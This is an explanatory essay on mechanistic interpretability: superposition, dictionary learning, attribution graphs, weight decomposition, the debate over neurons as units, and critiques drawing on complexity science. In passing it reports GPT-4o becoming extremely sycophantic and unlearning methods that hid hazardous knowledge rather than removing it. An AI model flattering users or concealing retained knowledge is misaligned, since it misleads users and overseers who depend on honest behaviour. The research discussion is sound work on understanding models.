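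Each task also lets a researcher change one detail of the prompt, such as swapping Mary for another name or a single quotation mark for a double one, and leave the rest alone. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for returning to indirect object identification, namely that the answer is one token and the template varies in controlled ways. Choosing what to swap is much harder when the behaviour is giving honest advice or writing a persuasive essay, because success depends on hundreds of tokens and there may be no second prompt that differs only in the relevant respect.

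The most complete explanations come from models that are small or specially trained. Researchers have almost fully explained modular addition in a one-layer network and the string-closing circuit in a sparse model. In GPT-2 small, the routing is clear, but the role of the MLP blocks is not. In Chinchilla 70B, researchers have explained only the last step well. They have since studied more varied behaviour in larger models using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another during a single run. The graphs depend on first finding the right features.

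## Is knowledge spread out, or have researchers used the wrong units?

A ship sailing north-east has a northward speed and an eastward speed, so its motion seems to be spread over two numbers. If the navigator turns the axes by 45 degrees, one number is enough. A fact in a network could also look scattered because of the choice of axes, as it did in the four-weight memory until the coordinates changed. So even if no neuron holds the Eiffel Tower's location, some other small part of the network might hold it.

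The strength of this reply depends on how good the alternative units are. Researchers have proposed directions that a second network learns from the activations, and pieces made by splitting up the weights. In late 2026, several of these researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual reason for distrusting neurons as units of explanation is superposition, the idea that networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point out that large language models can supply facts about little-known people, who presumably outnumber the neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) states the constraint behind the argument, which is that a layer with fewer neurons than independent concepts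 can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so some directions must overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a text can be about landmarks, recipes or chess. The network gives each topic a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

landmarks: (1, 0)

recipes: (−0.5, 0.87)

chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a topic, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that topic's direction, adds the products, and sets a negative total to zero.

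| Text is about | Activations | Landmarks | Recipes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landmarks | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| recipes | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| chess | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| landmarks and recipes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when a text has one topic, poorly when it has two and not at all when it has three, so its usefulness depends on how often topics appear together. If each of the three topics appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any topic have more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all texts.

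Ablating neurons in this layer gives confusing results. If the second neuron is set to zero, the layer still recognises landmarks, but a text about recipes now scores 0.25 for both recipes and chess. The first neuron is involved in all three topics. But each topic has an exact direction, so someone who knew the directions could read or change one topic at a time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to represent more features than it has neurons. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer neurons than features, then reconstruct the list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists assumptions behind the experiment, including that there are far more features than neurons and that some features matter more than others. When the features were present nearly all the time, the networks kept the most important ones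 and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the result with two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together could be mistaken for "apple".

In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the three topics above. Such a layer could therefore hold a great many features with little interference, as long as few are active together.

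Superposition therefore explains how knowledge could be distributed over neurons and still have small, exact locations. But the researchers chose the features of these toy networks in advance, so the experiments don't show that a language model's knowledge consists of a list of features that researchers could find.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover such a list. It takes the activations *x* from one place in the model, converts them into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the list:

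*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + … + *c*

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each *d* is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

(distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes every feature in use, with λ setting the size of the penalty. For the recipe text above, a dictionary that contains the recipe direction needs one feature with a strength of 1, while a dictionary made of the two neurons' own axes needs two features with a total strength of 1.37. Over many texts, the penalty therefore pushes training towards the three topic directions.

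In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists the features present in a run but doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace those links, researchers use a similar tool called a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input, also using only a few active features. Substituting transcoders for all the MLP blocks produces a replacement model whose MLP computations consist entirely of features.

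Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders whose features can write to every later layer. For each prompt, the researchers held the attention scores at their values from the real run and added a correction for whatever the transcoders missed. With both fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. An attribution graph shows the largest of these influences.

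One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had a more direct route to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

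This is good evidence of an intermediate step that is not visible in the output. It is also relevant to the failures of fact editing, because a model that works out the answer in two steps can go wrong at either step.

The graphs have large gaps, though. For one of Anthropic's test models, the replacement model without corrections agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable. The graphs also don't show why the heads attended where they did, because the method holds the attention scores fixed.

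### Whose features are they?

A deeper worry is that the features may be artifacts of the dictionary rather than parts of the model. The researcher chooses how many features to allow and how heavily to penalize their use, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. Even with these choices fixed, retraining the dictionary can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% appeared in both.

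Something similar seems to happen with transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features essentially duplicate single neurons, because they read and write in nearly the same directions as one neuron and are active when it is. The remaining features varied from one training run to the next and didn't match how the MLP block's output responds to small changes in its input. But they included many interpretable concepts that were missing from the neurons, so they may still be useful descriptions of what the model represents.

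Other critics doubt that a feature's interpretability is evidence that the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features' automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers. Text has a lot of structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the dictionary itself at random values, and these dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

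In March 2025, Lewis Smith and other researchers at Google DeepMind reported on their attempts to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message missing from the training data. A linear probe, which uses a single direction, was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar messages. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

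Defenders of dictionary learning can reply that a probe requires someone to choose a concept in advance, while a dictionary can find concepts nobody thought of. This is a good reason to use dictionaries for exploration, but it is weaker support for the claim that their features are the model's real units. If they were, a few features should have captured a concept that a single direction captured so well.

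Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, also note that sparse autoencoders often do poorly in causal tests. Their own method builds features from groups of neurons instead of learning directions from scratch, which keeps the features closer to the model's own mechanisms.

### Cutting up the weights

Dictionaries describe activations, but a fact persists between runs only in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore decompose the weights themselves. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and they call their method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

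*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

The vector *v* in each piece picks out one direction in the input, and *u* is what the piece adds to the output in response. In the four-weight memory, the two matrices that each stored one fact were pieces of this kind. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets them handle features in superposition. A leftover matrix, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

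One can write a matrix as such a sum in infinitely many ways. VPD looks for one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given input. A separate network estimates each piece's causal importance at every token, on a scale from 0 (the model can do without the piece here) to 1 (it can't). Training penalizes high importance values, with an extra penalty for pieces needed often. It also penalizes any change in the model's predictions when low-importance pieces are partly or completely removed, so a piece keeps a high value only if removing it would change those predictions.

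Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the answer. VPD requires the predictions to survive every combination of removals. Nobody can try them all, so the researchers use random combinations along with adversarial ones, which a search algorithm picks to disrupt the predictions as much as it can.

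They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Its 24 matrices yielded 9,972 pieces that were in use. On average, 205 of these pieces (2.1%) had some causal importance at a given token.

The table shows how well the model runs on its pieces, leaving out the leftover matrices. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it predicted equally well.

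| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| its original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| the important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| only the pieces with some importance at that token | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces account for most of the model's performance as measured by loss, but the last column shows that they perform only as well as a model barely an eighth of the way through training. Both descriptions are accurate because the late stages of training take a lot of computation to produce small improvements. This matters because what a model learns late may include much of its more obscure knowledge, and someone who thinks knowledge belongs to the whole network would look for it in the performance that the 205 pieces don't recover.

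The adversarial results are also mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. They say that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway. One possible reason is that an adversary with thousands of partly active pieces could assemble a computation that the model never performs on its own.

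With the usual training methods, VPD predicted better than transcoders with the same number of parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives, though VPD held up better than the transcoders on an objective it hadn't been trained for. The researchers also report that VPD's parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting.

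New units may help most in attention. Each attention layer in this model has six heads with 128 channels each, and a single matrix supplies the inputs for all of them, so a rank-one piece of that matrix can write to all six heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces with specialised functions that spanned several heads and interacted to carry out computations the researchers could interpret. Ablating heads one at a time would have made those computations look spread out, because the heads were the wrong units for them.

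As a proof of concept, they also rewrote by hand the part of the weights involved in predicting emoticons. Successful edits have been poor evidence of where knowledge is stored because methods like ROME search for any change that produces the desired output. Here the researchers used their account of the pieces to decide what to change, so a successful edit is better evidence that the account is right. The evidence would be stronger still if equally careful edits to other pieces failed, which is the comparison Wang and Veitch made for attention heads.

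Bushnaq and colleagues assume that any one input engages only some of a network's mechanisms, since otherwise nobody could divide the network into separate working parts. They note in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also saw signs that some of their purpose-built units did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the unit's direction or against it.

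### The cat and car neuron

One of the best-known arguments against using neurons as the unit of analysis came from a single neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a standard example of polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation.

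Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped to establish that view, but he retracted it in October 2026 in a long, informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he reinterprets the famous neuron. He looked again at the images that activated it, thought for a few seconds about what they had in common, and concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

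The pool table is stronger evidence for a V-shape detector than the cat and the car, because any two images have something in common. A V-shape detector should respond to pointed things that nobody had in mind when they wrote the description, and this one apparently does. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

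Cammarata calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, and then may start responding to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs were unrelated.

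Cammarata also describes a test that could distinguish the two explanations. If superposition were right, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated concepts into each one. He trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, using architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found that the smaller networks instead used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. In a modified network with the same size and training data as the original, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

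The numbers for language models are more tentative. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, can have positive or negative activations, and each of these two sides is called a pole. In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, the neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

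### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to this flexibility. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay defined single-meaning neurons too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron illustrates the objection, because its inputs share a history but someone who sees it fire still doesn't know whether the text contains two letters or is about home repairs. If any chain of associations counts as a single job, hardly any neuron could fail the test.

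Some of Cammarata's cases support his side better. One neuron in a frontier language model fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them, so the common property was already in the text and he only had to find it.

The change over time is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but thezvi points out that this is not directly comparable with the later figure of 90%. A closer comparison is Cammarata's current estimate, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, but it reflects both better tools and a different standard.

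Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a full picture, because neurons can do something quite different in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a plan for world domination whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Someone auditing neurons one at a time could label both accurately and still miss the plan.

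The technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activity into modes, each with a distinct role. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing.

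They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked whether it was good enough to make predictions:

- A model that saw only the description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.
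- Texts written to match the description made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive, because the description has to accurately predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. Telling relevant passages from random text is much easier. To answer Nanda's objection, the descriptions would have to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from very similar ones that don't.

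Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. But in the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to undoing nearly three-quarters of training. The conversion will be different for a large model, but a small percentage change in loss can evidently correspond to much of what a model has learned.

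### Readable neurons, distributed facts

Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, each fact need not have its own neuron. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which is probably too few for everything it has learned, but they can form about 47 billion pairs. A model could identify the Eiffel Tower by a combination of neurons for towers, France and tourist attractions, each with a clear meaning and each useful for many other subjects. The argument that models have learned about more people than they have neurons would then be sound, but it would show only that they use combinations, not that they pack unrelated concepts into one neuron.

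Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something close to this. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They describe facts as distributed but "still readable", because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

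One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single, simple function. It holds neither fact by itself, and removing it could weaken both, much as removing one transistor from a chip running Donkey Kong could stop any game that used the same operation.

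Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also provided evidence that most of the tested methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge hid it instead of removing it.

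If these results hold up, both sides of the dispute were partly right. Facts are distributed over many neurons, as the argument from distributed storage requires, but they can still be explained fairly briefly in terms of parts and what they contribute. The involvement of many components would therefore not mean that studying them is uninformative. However, the evidence is very recent, and most of it comes from one company that sells interpretability research and from a fellowship at a developer of language models.

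### Two correct accounts of one network

The three proposals divide the same kind of network into features, pieces of weights, or neurons. If each division predicts the network's behaviour, is the knowledge located in any of these units?

The difficulty appears even in a network with two hidden neurons. The network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The first neuron computes *a* + *b*. The second computes *a* + *b* − 1, with negative values set to zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

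| *a* | *b* | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says the network does binary addition. The first neuron counts the ones and the second is the carry, so the output is the last binary digit of the sum. Another says it does logic. The direction "first neuron minus second neuron" equals 1 whenever at least one input is on, and the second neuron indicates that both are on. Subtracting the second neuron from this direction gives the output, which is 1 only when exactly one input is on.

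Interventions don't show which account is right. With both inputs on, the first researcher switches off the carry, keeps the count at 2 and predicts an output of 2. The second switches off "both", keeps "at least one" at 1 and predicts an output of 1. Both predictions are correct, because the two interventions set the first neuron to different values.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem systematically in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies that researchers use. When they first found a circuit and then interpreted it, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and searched the network for it, different algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted different parts of it. More than one explanation still met stricter standards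 such as causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the explanation to match interventions on the network.

New inputs can sometimes help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the second neuron outputs 1, which fits "carry" but not "both inputs are on". Researchers could also reasonably prefer the shorter explanation, the one that appears again after retraining, or the one that uses the network's actual parts, but these preferences can conflict. Someone who wants to edit a model may also need a different explanation from someone who wants to monitor it. Explanations based on patterns across the whole network may have the same problem, since several patterns might fit the same behaviour.

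The two researchers do agree that setting the second neuron to zero changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs the same. Causal localisation is still possible in that sense, because the effect of changing a part doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But whether that part holds a carry or the knowledge that both inputs are on depends on which account one chooses.

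## Does complexity rule out explanation from the parts?

Researchers who study neurons, features or pieces of weights disagree about which parts to divide a network into. Some critics think no division will help, because a large model is too complex to explain from its parts, just as the weather is too complex to forecast from the movements of molecules.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, makes this case in full. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

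1. A complex system has a huge number of components with many weak, nonlinear connections between them, and it has properties that a few such components would lack. Scientists study these systems through their higher-level patterns.
2. Large AI models are complex systems, and their complexity is part of what makes them powerful.
3. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills about a paragraph.
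4. Shortening the description that much discards the rare cases, where the risks often lie.
5. More than a decade of research on the parts has produced almost nothing of lasting value.
6. Models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers, so the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, as representation engineering does, and devoting less research to neurons and circuits. They compare a model to a driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spaces and can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved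 long ago.

### Taking apart and putting together

The idea that large systems need laws of their own has a long history in physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepted reductionism, the claim that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied the "constructionist" claim, which people often confuse with it, that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them.

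One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen slips through the base and back about thirty billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. The same laws govern all three, but only the largest has a lasting orientation. Superconductivity shows how hard it can be to foresee such changes. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed thirty years before they explained it.

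Anderson gives Hendrycks and Hiscott less support than he seems to. Near the end of the paper, he says that building a system up from its parts is all but impossible, but that taking it apart can be very fruitful, as when biologists traced genetics to biochemistry. Interpretability researchers mostly take systems apart. They start with something the finished network does, such as choosing "Mary" over "John", and look for what produces it. Anderson's warning applies to the more ambitious hope of using a list of parts to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried.

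### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defined complex systems much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, as many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Simon accepted that inferring the behaviour of the whole from the parts is hard in practice. But he thought complex systems very often consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and that scientists can use this structure to study them.

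To explain why such systems are common, he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on.

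If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes a unit in about nine of every ten (0.99¹⁰). Hora has to assemble 111 units per watch, but Simon estimates that Tempus still takes about 4,000 times as long. That estimate leaves out some of Hora's work, and a full count gives about 2,000. Simon argues that complex systems with stable intermediate stages are the ones that have time to evolve.

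He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. An example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, so one thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their overall temperatures. If a neural network were nearly decomposable, researchers could study its subsystems one at a time.

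In Herbert Simon's parable, a watchmaker who builds from stable subassemblies loses less work when interrupted. The parable doesn't show that trained networks have such parts. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training stops, so stable units have no obvious advantage. A transformer's layers also aren't well separated, because each one reads from and adds to the same running total, the residual stream. Simon warned that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding.

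The effect of many weak connections depends on how they add up, so the first premise doesn't settle the question either. Suppose one component changes an activation by 1, and a thousand others each change it by 0.01. If the small changes are randomly positive or negative, they typically add up to about 0.3, and the strong component still matters most. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10 and outweigh the strong component. A researcher can safely start by ignoring the weak connections only in the first case.

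Researchers have found signs of both situations in real networks. In the modular addition network, particular neurons affected the output almost entirely through one frequency. In many newer language models, though, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, so studying layers separately could be quite misleading.

### Molecules are interchangeable and weights are not

Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules, and physics explains why. Take a gas molecule of mass *m* bouncing between the walls of a cubic box with sides of length *L*. If it moves towards one wall at speed *v*, it hits that wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds, and its momentum changes by 2*mv* each time. Its average force on the wall is therefore *mv*²/*L*. Adding this up for *N* molecules and dividing by the wall's area, *L*², gives:

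pressure = *N* × *m* × (average of *v*²) / volume

In an idealised gas, whose molecules don't attract each other, temperature is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion. The law connecting pressure, volume and temperature can therefore be derived without tracking individual molecules. So an explanation from the parts can rely on the few facts about them that matter, in this case one average, without describing every part.

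Such derivations aren't always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. They think it might likewise be hard or impossible to turn low-level explanations of a network into higher-level ones.

The average works for a gas because any two of its molecules are interchangeable, but weights aren't. Swapping the top right and bottom left weights of the four-weight memory gives [[2, 2], [1, −1]], which returns (4, 0) for the Eiffel Tower instead of (3, 1). The swap erases the stored fact without changing the average weight.

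Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish knowledge-out from knowledge-in emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce something complex, as in a fluid. In knowledge-in emergence, evolution or learning adjusts the parts individually to absorb information from a complex environment. They put brains, economies and language models in the second group.

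The comparison with the weather is therefore weaker than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. In a language model, the details lost in averaging may be the knowledge researchers want to explain. Useful patterns may still exist at the level of the whole, but complexity doesn't guarantee them. A terabyte of random numbers, for example, is extremely hard to describe but has no higher-level pattern.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

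Explaining a terabyte-sized model in a paragraph of about a kilobyte would mean compressing it a billionfold. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if this were possible, someone could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. That seems right for an explanation that reproduces everything the model does. But explanations usually cover one thing at a time, and nobody expects a paragraph to explain all of physiology. Half a page is enough to describe how a small network does modular addition.

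*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a similar success in the image model InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues studied a circuit for detecting curves that spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. They could summarise it in a few sentences. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into curve detectors. Many neurons do the same job at different angles, which made the description much shorter. As a test, the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

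Hinton may well be right that nobody could have written down simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, but that doesn't mean nobody can describe the method a network has learned. A pedestrian is a much harder case than a curve, though. Length alone is also not a good measure of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but they note that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

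The premise about rare cases is stronger, but it applies to every kind of summary. One number that summarises ten thousand neurons discards even more detail than a circuit diagram. A number that correctly predicts whether a model will be honest on 99 prompts out of 100 may still fail on the prompt where honesty matters most.

Studying the parts has sometimes helped researchers understand unusual failures. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for nested lists and used it to predict that the model would fail on very long ones. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made this mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

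### Past failures and missing layers

Two of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list show how an interpretation can mislead. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the model. In a 2021 case, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT seemed to follow a pattern, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.

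The BERT result is a good reason to distrust labels based on a few examples. The saliency result matters less here, because saliency maps rank parts of the input and don't describe how the parts of the network work together. The record has also improved since the commentary appeared in May 2025, with Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers and Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of weights.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists practical benefits of the research. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. But he concedes that he has no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its system prompt and the later stages of its training. As far as is publicly known, the diagnosis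 didn't involve examining any circuits or weights. The lack of a safety success is a fair reason to question how much funding the field should get, but it doesn't show that explanation from the parts is impossible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the removal of layers a strong argument for their approach, but they give no figures for how much behaviour survives. Some is likely to survive, because each layer adds to a running total and removing one leaves the other layers' contributions in place. Other parts can also take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

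Removing a layer also changes the organisation of the network, so the test can't show that organisation matters more than components. Many individual transistors were also dispensable in Jonas and Kording's processor, but engineers still explain a processor by its parts.

### Predicting a system without running it

Astronomers can predict the Earth's position millions of years ahead without calculating it for every day in between. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut, and the only way to learn its future state is to let it go through all the steps. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that an advanced AI acting in a complex environment would plausibly be irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour would be to run it in that exact environment, and knowing its circuits wouldn't help. As a warning, he cites the Human Brain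 Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion trying to build a predictive model of the brain.

But a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable in other ways. Consider a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applied repeatedly to 27, the rule takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps. Yet anyone who understands the rule can predict that an odd number will always be followed by an even one, because tripling an odd number and adding 1 gives an even number.

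A commenter named Erik made much the same reply to Park, arguing that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it works inside could predict that it will win. Park agrees that simplified models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, though he expects those predictions to be limited in scope. He is much more doubtful that examining circuits is a practical way to get them.

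The ecologists whose work he relies on also say that people can often explain the behaviour of a complex ecosystem in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it. Irreducibility is therefore an obstacle to prediction more than to explanation. It is an equal obstacle to studying patterns across the whole network, because no summary could predict the details either.

### The assumption of explanatory optimism

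Kästner and Crook reply that mechanistic interpretability already studies the network as a whole. They say it aims to find a network's functional organisation, meaning how the relevant components work together to produce its behaviour. These components needn't be neurons or layers and can be spread across many of them. Kästner and Crook also count representation engineering as part of mechanistic interpretability, although its developers presented it as an alternative to the field.

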